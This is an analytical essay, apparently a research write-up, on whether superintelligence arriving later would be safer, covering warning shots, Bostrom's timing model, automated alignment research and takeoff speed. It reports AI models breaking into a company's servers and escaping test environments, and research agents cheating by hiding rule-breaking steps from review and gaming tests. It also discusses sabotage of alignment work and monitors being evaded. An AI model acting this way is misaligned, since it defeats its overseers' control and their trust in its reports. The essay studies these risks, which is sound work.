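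Each government would also need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. Under *Plan A*, the proposal by Kokotajlo's team, both would control where new chips go, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could inspect. Monitoring equipment would show each side what the other's chips were doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the proposal, says in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this technology would take one to two years to get ready.

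If a full effort began in January 2027, the equipment would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. Inspectors would then have to install it and check that nobody had tampered with it. This would leave little or no time to spare before the end of 2028, even if the two governments negotiated while engineers worked. Kokotajlo's team gives only a 5–20% chance that anything like its plan will happen.

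Engineers can start developing the equipment before there is a treaty or another warning shot. Alexander has already recommended grants for organisations doing this work. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The FRONTIER Act is a small example. Subramanyam was able to propose rules on containment within five weeks of OpenAI's announcement because there was already a bill to add them to. If people use years without a warning shot to prepare laws and equipment, they can respond faster to the next one, which can lower the risk.

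### Whether a later arrival brings more warnings

Warning shots may depend on what AI can do rather than on how much time has passed. A model that can't find weaknesses in software won't break into another company's servers, however many years people use it. If incidents like the one in July begin at a certain level of capability, reaching that level later would delay the incidents too.

Suppose that people need three years after a warning shot to put an enforced rule in place, and that superintelligence arrives two years after the first warning shot. The rule comes a year too late. A ten-year stall in AI progress before the warning shot would not change this, because it would delay both the warning shot and superintelligence by ten years. But if a slowdown after the warning shot stretched the two years to four, the rule would be in force a year before superintelligence arrived.

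This objection was stronger before July 2026. Now that the Hugging Face incident has happened, any further delay gives people more time to respond to it. The objection still holds for people who think only a much worse incident would lead to strong rules, since such an incident may require more capable models.

More time at a dangerous level of capability can also bring more incidents. Suppose that serious, visible failures happen at random about once a year while models of a certain strength are in use. The chance of at least one failure is 63% if AI stays at that level for a year and 98% if it stays there for four. A slow takeoff would therefore bring more warnings than a fast one, even if superintelligence arrived on the same date in both cases.

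The events of 2026 fit the view that capability matters most. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Three companies had similar failures at about the same stage of development. However, one company's disclosure may have led the others to search their own records, so the timing of the announcements is weaker evidence than it looks.

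Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the largest kind of warning shot will happen. Commenting on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about AI systems that seek power, he said he didn't expect misaligned AI to do trillions of dollars of damage without causing an existential catastrophe. A system would have to be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to cause the catastrophe, and Soares thought this range was too narrow for AI to land in.

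How long AI spends in a narrow range of capability depends on how fast it is improving. A range that takes two months to cross at full speed would take 20 months at a tenth of the speed. The damage also depends on what a system has access to. Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A fairly weak system might therefore do great harm if people had put it in charge of something important, although trillions of dollars in damage would be a lot even then.

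The Hugging Face incident did far less damage than that, so it doesn't count against Soares's prediction. But it shows that AI systems can visibly escape their developers' control well before they can take over. People can benefit from such small warnings only if they act on them without waiting for a large one.

Soares thought civilisation would go on deploying risky AI even after a warning shot. He compared this to the failure after COVID-19 to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Trump did order a pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, but only in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. A response that slow would come too late if superintelligence arrived within three years of the warning.

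After July 2026, people responded faster than that but did less. OpenAI delayed Astra and then released it. The White House secured promises within ten weeks, but five months after the break-in, no federal law restricted what the companies could build.

### Incidents that become normal or speed up a race

People may also get used to incidents. This seems to have happened inside OpenAI before July. The employee who spoke to Booth said that models had escaped from test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. That disclosure drew a much smaller reaction than the one in July.

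In government, repetition seems at first to have had the opposite effect. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications, so they did no harm, but they led to a stronger demand from the White House than the break-in had. Officials may have taken them more seriously because of what had happened in July. Nobody knows whether officials would react the same way to a tenth such incident or by then see it as an ordinary software fault.

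A warning shot can also speed up the race, because it shows what the technology can do. A government that sees AI models break into a company on their own may want such models itself, or fear that a rival will have them first. OpenAI expects other developers, including those that publish their models openly, to have models with comparable abilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. Someone who fears those attacks could reasonably argue for building stronger models for defence as quickly as possible.

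Most public responses in 2026 favored caution over a faster race. OpenAI paused some of its training, the White House asked for audits, and Trump and Xi talked about guardrails. The race could still speed up, because military and intelligence agencies don't announce their plans, and OpenAI's rivals could use its pause to catch up.

The incident also did little lasting damage, and OpenAI chose to publish a detailed account of it. After a more harmful one, Congress might pass a strict law within weeks, or the government might pay to build defences quickly. If the company responsible kept quiet and the victim never traced the attack, nobody else would know there was anything to respond to.

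## Alignment research done by AI systems near arrival

Some people think a year of alignment research just before superintelligence arrives will be worth far more than a year of it in 2026, even with the same number of researchers. By then researchers will have very capable models to study, and AI systems may do most of the research themselves. If so, superintelligence might be hardly riskier in 2028 than in 2038, provided people get enough time with very capable systems just before it arrives.

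### Trading early months for late ones

The argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing what those systems will be like, and they might do most of their useful work then. Lawmakers can also make better use of time when powerful AI is in use, because they mostly respond to technology that already exists. The public can adapt to AI by living with it.

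AI systems could also take over much of the alignment research. A company would use each model to help align the next, slightly more capable one. For this to work, it must be much easier to build an AI that helps with alignment than to solve alignment, and easier for people to judge alignment research than to do it. The models must become useful before they become dangerous. Their capabilities also have to improve gradually, because after a large jump a company might have only a weak model to help it align a far stronger one.

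If all this holds, people might gain by accepting an earlier arrival in exchange for a longer takeoff. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in six years, after a one-year takeoff, but could instead arrive in five years, after an 18-month takeoff. The earlier arrival would remove 18 months before takeoff and add six months during it, which is better if a month during takeoff is worth more than three months before it.

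The argument doesn't favour an early date in itself. If takeoff lasted 18 months in both cases, arrival in 2045 would still look safer than arrival in 2030, because people would have the same number of months during takeoff and many more before it. A company also can't simply choose a long takeoff, because the length depends largely on the technology.

### A model with a burst of safety progress

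The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models the idea numerically. The model starts with the probability that AI would kill everyone if someone launched it today. Each year, safety research removes a percentage of the remaining risk, and that percentage depends on the phase.

Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so progress on safety is moderate. Once an AGI system is ready but not yet in wide use, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to do safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers run out of easy problems.

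| Phase | Length | Remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| From then on | No limit | 2% |

If the starting risk is p₀, and each phase lasts t years and removes a share g of the remaining risk per year, then

risk at launch = p₀ × (1 − g₁)^t₁ × (1 − g₂)^t₂ × …

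The remaining risk falls by about 30% in the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then by a quarter of what is left in the following year. The total reduction over these 16 months is 48%. Before AGI exists, when the risk falls by 5% a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%, using the 5% rate both before AGI exists and in the five-year phase.

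| AGI exists | Risk if launched at once | After a pause of 0.3 years | After 1.3 years | After 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 35% | 26% | 20% |
| In 5 years | 39% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| In 10 years | 30% | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| In 20 years | 18% | 12% | 9% | 7% |

A developer that has AGI now and pauses for 1.3 years before launching faces a 26% risk at launch, compared with 30% for one that gets AGI in ten years and launches immediately. A short pause once AGI exists can therefore reduce risk more than a decade of earlier research. But for a pause of any given length, getting AGI later is safer. Ten extra years before AGI lower the risk by 40%, with or without a pause.

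The model also gives no safety reason to reach AGI sooner. If a developer has AGI now and pauses for 6.3 years, the risk at launch is 20%. If AGI comes in five years and the developer pauses for 1.3 years, the launch date and the 20% risk are the same, because the burst of progress removes the same share of the risk whenever it happens. Over longer periods, reaching AGI early is slightly worse, since progress eventually drops to 2% a year. A launch 11.3 years from now has an 18% risk if AGI exists today and a 16% risk if AGI takes another ten years.

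Bostrom nevertheless recommends moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues from the welfare of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with a successful one. On these figures, launching at once gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%.

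One of Bostrom's scenarios shows how far this aim can differ from minimising risk. AGI is due in ten years, the starting risk is 50%, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. If people can't change the arrival date, Bostrom finds that they should pause for 1.3 years afterwards, which leaves a risk of 16%. If they can also bring that date forward, they should get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch ten years sooner, at a risk of 26%. In this scenario, the benefit of reaching longer and better lives earlier outweighs the extra ten percentage points of risk.

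In a simpler version of the model, with a single rate of safety progress, the best launch date is early if progress is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, it is best to launch at once because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is 9.4 years at 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and just under a year at 99%, because the work is soon done. The risk would keep falling after each of these dates. At 10% a year, a launch on the best date still carries a 19% chance of extinction. Bostrom's optimal dates therefore don't show how the risk depends on the launch date, though his assumptions about safety progress bear on it directly.

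Those assumptions are guesses, because nobody has measured how much of the risk researchers would remove in their first months with AGI. Bostrom's figures also describe extinction rather than misalignment. But AI systems have begun to do alignment research, which gives some evidence about how much they could help.

### What AI researchers have achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude a problem that resembles supervising something smarter than oneself. A larger language model has to learn from training examples that a small one has labeled, with many mistakes. Results are scored from 0, where the larger model does no better than the small one, to 1, where it does as well as if all the labels had been correct.

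Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

Some of the agents' ideas were hard to reuse. The best method, which they had found using data on which chatbot answers people prefer, also worked for mathematics and programming, but another promising one failed for programming. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough, and that the idea may still work.

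In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten known faults in models, one at a time. The faults included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and cheating on tasks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent devised a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five tests.

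For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on another test that the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose to test on larger models still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. The agents had to keep a model's general ability largely intact, so they couldn't succeed by making it useless.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

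The contest favored the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of their lead was luck. Still, Chen and colleagues report an early trial on a much stronger model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on the ten faults. Chen and colleagues caution that these scores don't measure alignment as a whole.

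AI systems can therefore already do some alignment research faster and more cheaply than people, at least when a score shows whether an idea worked. For faults that can be scored this way, a few more years of human research before takeoff may matter little, because agents could repeat much of it in days. People still had to choose the faults and build the tests. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to shift from inventing methods to designing good tests.

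### Work that AI can't hurry

AI agents are well suited to research that uses short experiments, such as half-hour training runs. They can write code, run thousands of small experiments and look for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But a training run for a leading model may take months, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second research team adds almost nothing if it repeats the work of the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He gives the example of engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. They can't do it in ten minutes with today's tools, however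 many of them there are, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents does something similar for research. But someone has to develop these tools too. Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research on AI:

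- If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, there is no extra limit and an intelligence explosion could proceed as standard models predict.
- If the tools improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens at a slower pace.
- If the tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, research may become permanently faster without continuing to accelerate.

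Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The experiments on Claude give mixed evidence on whether this similarity hinders research. In the study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and did worse than nine that each started from a different direction. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and the agents' success.

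However, AI could speed up serial work, which adding more people can't do. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of serial thinking in three months. Its progress would then be limited by how fast its experiments run and how fast people review its work.

Suppose a research programme would take people ten years. Eight of those years go on thinking, programming and small experiments, and two on large training runs, human review and decisions. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast and the second part takes as long as before, the programme takes a little over two years, nearly all of it spent on the second part. Doing the first part 1,000 times as fast would save less than another month.

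Trammell's limits apply to AI capabilities as well as to alignment, so they could slow takeoff and give alignment researchers more time. How much this helps depends largely on which kind of research needs people more. Developers can often tell from a score whether a model has become better at programming, so they can leave much of that work to agents. It is harder to score whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody can safely test, and people may want to judge that evidence themselves.

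If AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research tenfold, 30 months of progress in both takes three months. Alignment research needn't fall further behind in the number of experiments completed or ideas tried, but the people who review the results have three months instead of 30 to understand them. People who have to reach agreements also have less time. For example, two governments still have to decide whether they trust each other enough to sign a treaty, even if an AI system can draft it in minutes.

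### Research by a system that may be misaligned

Using AI to solve alignment is circular because people would need AI systems they can already trust to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Misaligned systems might sabotage the research or design successors that share their goals, and they may have more expertise in alignment than the people checking their work.

The agents in the 2026 experiments sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to examine 1,601 attempts, and found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. That count leaves out any cheating the monitors missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a test, or hid a rule-breaking step so that their code would pass review.

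The agents in the earlier study also found shortcuts, although the researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to them. In the mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. In the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models' solutions tended to be correct.

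*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if the agents are honest and mean no harm. A company would then deploy a misaligned system believing it was safe. The paper is concerned with the many tasks in alignment research that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

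It gives several reasons why AI may do worse than people on such tasks. Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. The mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. AI systems that share their training may also make the same mistakes, so having them check one another is less useful. Three independent reviewers that each miss a serious error 30% of the time will all miss it in 2.7% of cases, but three copies that always miss the same errors will all miss it in 30% of cases.

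Two approaches might help. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the good behavior carries over to tasks people can't check. Or they could use scalable oversight, a family of methods that give people help, often from other AI systems, in supervising a system more capable than themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers these the leading candidates but says both face new difficulties when the work is alignment research.

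Giving agents problems with a clear score avoids some of the danger. Even a misaligned agent can find a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive users, and people can test that model without trusting the agent. This approach works less well as the research moves from known faults to predicting how a system will behave on the first critical try, because nobody can score those predictions in advance.

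Small errors can also build up when each model helps to align the next. If, for example, a company goes through six generations of models and each has a 95% chance of passing good goals on to its successor, the chance that all six succeed is about 74%. Extra time between generations would help if people used it to raise the 95%, for instance by having different researchers repeat the most important experiments.

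Tests before launch have limits as well. In a further version of his model, Bostrom assumes that a system fails a safety test with the same probability that it would cause a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In one scenario, such tests lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3% and lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years. He doesn't model a system that recognises the test and behaves well in order to pass. He stresses that testing is useful only if people are willing to delay the launch when the results are bad.

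### The last months

Kokotajlo says that AI researchers might solve alignment in a few years, while people alone would probably need more than a decade. He is imagining a billion honest, human-level AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as people. They would do 100 billion person-years of work in a year. In under ten seconds, they would match all the work humans have done in the field so far, which is 27,000 person-years by the highest estimate. Since Kokotajlo still allows them a few years, he presumably expects something other than the amount of thinking to limit their progress.

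His plan for creating those researchers is also slow. Developers would first set up strong controls on AI they don't trust, with separately trained models monitoring one another. They would then use better training and interpretability to build honest AI systems at the level of top human experts, and only after that hand over most of the research.

Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that his team doesn't think people are just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. On this view, months near arrival may be more valuable than earlier ones, but a few of them won't be enough.

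The argument for late work therefore changes the original claim but does not refute it. The most important factor is the time between the first AI systems that can do alignment research well and the first that could take control. That gap could be as short in 2045 as in 2028. Earlier years still help because people can spend them building the tests, monitors and oversight methods that would let them trust AI systems to do alignment research later. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, AI systems may be able to do this research before anyone knows how to check it.

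The leading company could gain some time for alignment research near AGI's arrival by pausing while it is ahead. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. In his model, a three-month pause just after AGI arrives would cut the remaining risk by about 26%, for example from 50% to 37%. A longer pause would need the agreement of competitors, or a government that could hold them back.

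Anthropic has tried a small version of this before reaching that point. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

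The delay will probably change the arrival date very little. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

But the company can still gain more than three days of alignment work. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. That is more than twice the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese counted there in 2025. If 100 people do alignment research for six weeks, they add about 12 person-years, although newcomers to the subject may need most of the six weeks to become useful.

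Amodei also announced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model more capable than any before it, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. This gives people some time to study each model before it is used to help build its successor. Amodei proposed a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how long each rule would delay two later stages of AI if developers followed it throughout takeoff.

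| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates. The longer wait is assumed to begin in January 2027 and to cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. He thinks even 14 days would be worthwhile, partly as practice.

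Others disagree about whether a two-week wait is long enough to matter. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks it would stop a runaway loop in which AI improves itself without review. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself, so waits of 14 days each would give people 84 days in total.

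The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. In Bostrom's model, six weeks of research removes about 0.6% of the remaining risk if done before AGI exists and about 13% if done just after. If he is roughly right, Anthropic would do far more good by repeating its delay when its models are close to replacing its researchers. Competitors would also be most tempted to overtake it then.

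## What else differs between an early and a late arrival

A superintelligence built in 2045 would differ from one built in 2028 in more than how much people had prepared for it. Takeoff might be faster or slower, the AI might work on different principles, and a different company or government might control it. Any of these could raise or lower the risk. Changing the arrival date would change some of these factors, so they matter when deciding whether to delay. Others are only evidence about what the world is already like, and waiting would not change them.

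### Takeoff speed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that an early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, because less hardware overhang would have built up. He wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. A slow takeoff would give developers more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and coordination seemed easier on short timelines.

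An invented example shows how an overhang builds up. Suppose developers could first build AGI in 2028, with a training run that uses 5% of the world's AI computing power. They could then scale the system up at most twentyfold before running out of chips. Now suppose a law forbids such runs until 2038, while the world's AI computing power grows by half each year. By 2038 the world has about 58 times as much computing power for AI, so the same run uses less than 0.1% of the total and developers could scale up more than a thousandfold.

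A late arrival creates this overhang only if something holds back AI without holding back chip production. The room to grow would still be twentyfold if the law had also stopped chipmakers from adding capacity, or if there had been no law and AGI had turned out to need 58 times as much computing power.

Altman's argument also assumes that the overhang is small now, which is doubtful. Companies are still spending more on computing each year. If they built AGI soon, most of the world's chips would be doing other work, and they could quickly buy or rent many more. If they kept scaling up until their largest training runs used half of all AI chips, they could at most double the number they used. On this view, an early arrival comes with more overhang.

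If developers are missing one crucial idea for AGI, a later discovery makes for a larger jump in capabilities, because chips pile up until somebody has the idea. There is less room for such a jump if developers get to AGI through ever larger training runs, because they use up the spare chips along the way.

Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* criticizes Altman for trying to get more AI chips made, which would create the overhang he warned about. Extra chips wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slower, because the date it ends isn't fixed and they could bring that forward as well as the start. Some people reply to the criticism that anything that speeds up AI now, including more chips, does make takeoff slower. A commenter on the article traced this belief to the assumption that takeoff ends on a fixed date. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in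 2047, a takeoff that began in 2040 would last seven years, and one that began in 2045 would last only two.

Forethought expects an early arrival to come with a faster takeoff, for two reasons. The first is that AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software changes fastest, and Forethought expects AI to take over the faster kinds of work first. If better software is enough to set off an intelligence explosion, superintelligence comes earlier and more abruptly than if the explosion has to wait for chip factories. The second reason is that if each improvement in AI is easy, both the wait for AGI and the takeoff are short.

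Two forecasting models support this link. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a model that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy. He measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it, so most of his takeoff happens before AGI. His best guess was that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ calculations. He also worked out how his forecast would change if training took 100,000 times fewer calculations.

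| Length of takeoff | Chance if AGI needs about 10³⁶ calculations | Chance if it needs about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The lower requirement brings AGI sooner and also shortens takeoff. In Davidson's model, the length of takeoff depends mainly on how much harder it is to automate all cognitive work than to automate a fifth of it. If AGI is fairly easy to build, that difference can't be very large. In January 2023, Kokotajlo tried the model with a lower requirement and a smaller difference. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with an intelligence explosion in mid-2028.

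The other model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from Kokotajlo's team and tracks how quickly AI's contribution to research doubles once AI does all the research. In the fastest takeoffs, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The team had assumed in *AI 2027* that each would take about 70% as long as the last. In the new model, 17% of all simulations are at least that fast, compared with 35% of those in which AI outperforms the best human programmers by 2027.

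Part of this link comes from an assumption the team built into the model, that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably also improves quickly at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The rest arises because some of the same factors make automation more powerful both before and after AI takes over coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from coding, so it forecasts a date but not a takeoff. METR warns that superhuman research taste could make takeoff faster than its model suggests.

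Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was real. In December 2025 he wrote that part of him expected an extremely fast takeoff on longer timelines. He reasoned that a vast amount of computing power would have accumulated by then, and that the first methods to work would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. His team has since forecast a somewhat slower takeoff, because its model now accounts for the time it takes to train a new system before better software has any effect. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

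Davidson also finds that if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a slower takeoff brings AGI earlier, which seems to favour Altman. AI that is good enough to help with research appears sooner and speeds up the rest of the work. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three. For example, if a five-year takeoff meant AI could do a fifth of cognitive work in 2030 and all of it in 2035, a three-year takeoff would move those dates to 2035 and 2038.

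Forethought and Altman can both be right because they are comparing different things. If we don't know how hard AGI is to build, an early arrival suggests that it was easy, and therefore that takeoff will be fast. For a given level of difficulty, putting AI to work on research as soon as possible can make progress both earlier and more gradual. This second effect mostly concerns the years before AGI. Davidson thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence will probably take less than a year unless people decide to go slower.

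News of an early arrival is therefore a reason to expect a fast takeoff and a higher risk, which supports the evidential reading of "later is safer". But a delay wouldn't necessarily slow takeoff. A ban on large training runs could make takeoff faster once it ended, while a limit on chip production could make it slower.

### The kind of AI

If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, developers will probably have built it from language models or with their help. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think that an early arrival might be safer. A language model learns from human writing, so it understands a lot about what people value before anyone trains it to be helpful. Developers then only have to get it to act on those values. Forethought contrasts this with an AI trained from scratch on a strategy game such as StarCraft, which would learn how to win but nothing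 about what people care about.

Researchers once expected AGI to come from training that didn't begin with human writing. They would then have had to write down human values in a form a machine could pursue and teach the machine to understand human society. Language models seem to make both tasks much easier. Developers may lose this advantage if later systems don't begin with human writing.

But a system can understand human values without sharing them, as a successful fraudster does. After language models learn from text, developers also train them with rewards, which could push them away from what they learned. Evan Hubinger estimates that training on long real-world tasks is far more dangerous than training on text alone. If companies do much more training on such tasks, even a superintelligence built in 2028 might keep little of the advantage that comes from text.

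Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the really dangerous AI will have a different design from language models. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent, because they get nearly all their ability from imitating people. Human brains rely more on planning and on learning from what works. People invented farming, science and computers without anyone to imitate, so Byrnes concludes that a much more powerful way of learning exists. He expects researchers to discover it eventually, probably within 5 to 25 years.

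He also expects it to need remarkably little work and equipment.

| | Language models | Byrnes's "brain-like" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system | Giant data centres | About one gaming graphics card |
| Research from the first impressive results to superintelligence | Millions of person-years, in *AI 2027* | 0–30 person-years |
| Who could train a superintelligence | A handful of companies | Tens of thousands of groups around the world |

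On these assumptions, the new design could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. The world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems, so ten more years of chip production would hardly matter. Governments couldn't find the developers by watching large data centres. These systems would also be little help with alignment, because by the time they could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for them.

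Byrnes expects such a system to be harder to align because it would learn from rewards instead of imitating people. It would look for whatever plan earned the most reward, and that plan might include deceiving its developers unless they had chosen the rewards very well. Human minds are of this type, yet people can care about others. Byrnes studies how human social instincts produce that care, hoping to find rewards that would do the same for AI. He puts the chance of doom at about 90%.

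Byrnes argues that a much better design could exist even though nobody has found it, because valuable ideas can remain undiscovered for a long time. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that has gone unsolved for many years despite a $1 million prize. The experiments by Chen and colleagues cast doubt on his expectation that language models would remain research tools, comparable to a search engine, and would struggle with problems far from anything in their training data. In those experiments, agents running on a language model devised better training methods than human researchers did, at least for faults that a test could score.

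If language models can do original research, they may also invent the next design. Kokotajlo expects major changes in how AI works to begin soon after AI greatly speeds up research. If so, an early date for AGI wouldn't guarantee that the superintelligence that followed was a language model. The first automated researchers might learn from human writing and, within a year, build a successor that didn't. Byrnes says he isn't sure it matters who discovers the new design. But it matters a good deal for the link between date and risk, because if language models can discover the dangerous design, it could arrive in 2028 as well as in 2045.

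The behaviour of current AI gives some reason for hope. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Liron said in early 2026 that using coding agents had made him slightly less pessimistic. He had once expected an AI to go to dangerous extremes even for a simple task like making coffee, but the agents did hours of skilled work and then stopped to wait for instructions. Byrnes replied that the more powerful AI he fears would have a different disposition. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so even language models don't reliably stay within their limits.

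The kind of AI could matter as much as preparation time. To use invented numbers, suppose a superintelligent language model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and a brain-like system has a 60% chance. If 90% of early superintelligences are language models, the average risk for an early arrival is 24%. If only half of late superintelligences are language models, the average risk for a late arrival is 40%. The extra research time would then have to reduce the risk for both designs by more than two-fifths to make the late arrival safer. Someone who thinks Hubinger's worry is serious would assign the two designs more similar risks.

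Byrnes still wants AGI to arrive later, other things equal. He thinks alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready, and extra years would let them study the dangerous design before it works. Waiting doesn't make that design any worse. A late arrival is linked to it mostly because lateness is a sign that language models weren't enough.

A delay that affects only language models could change the kind of AI that arrives as well as the date. Byrnes fears that campaigns to pause AI concentrate on large language models and leave alone the researchers who are looking for a replacement. Some of those researchers already present their work as a safer alternative. A ban on giant training runs would hardly affect people who experiment with small models, so it could give them time to build superintelligence first.

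### Who builds it

A few companies, nearly all American, are now close to the front. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind and that 12% was still a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. Forethought thinks that by 2045 China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead, and that governments will be more likely to run the leading projects themselves.

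One of the two people who made Forethought's estimates assigned each country a probability of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 10% |
| 2035 | 55% | 30% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% |

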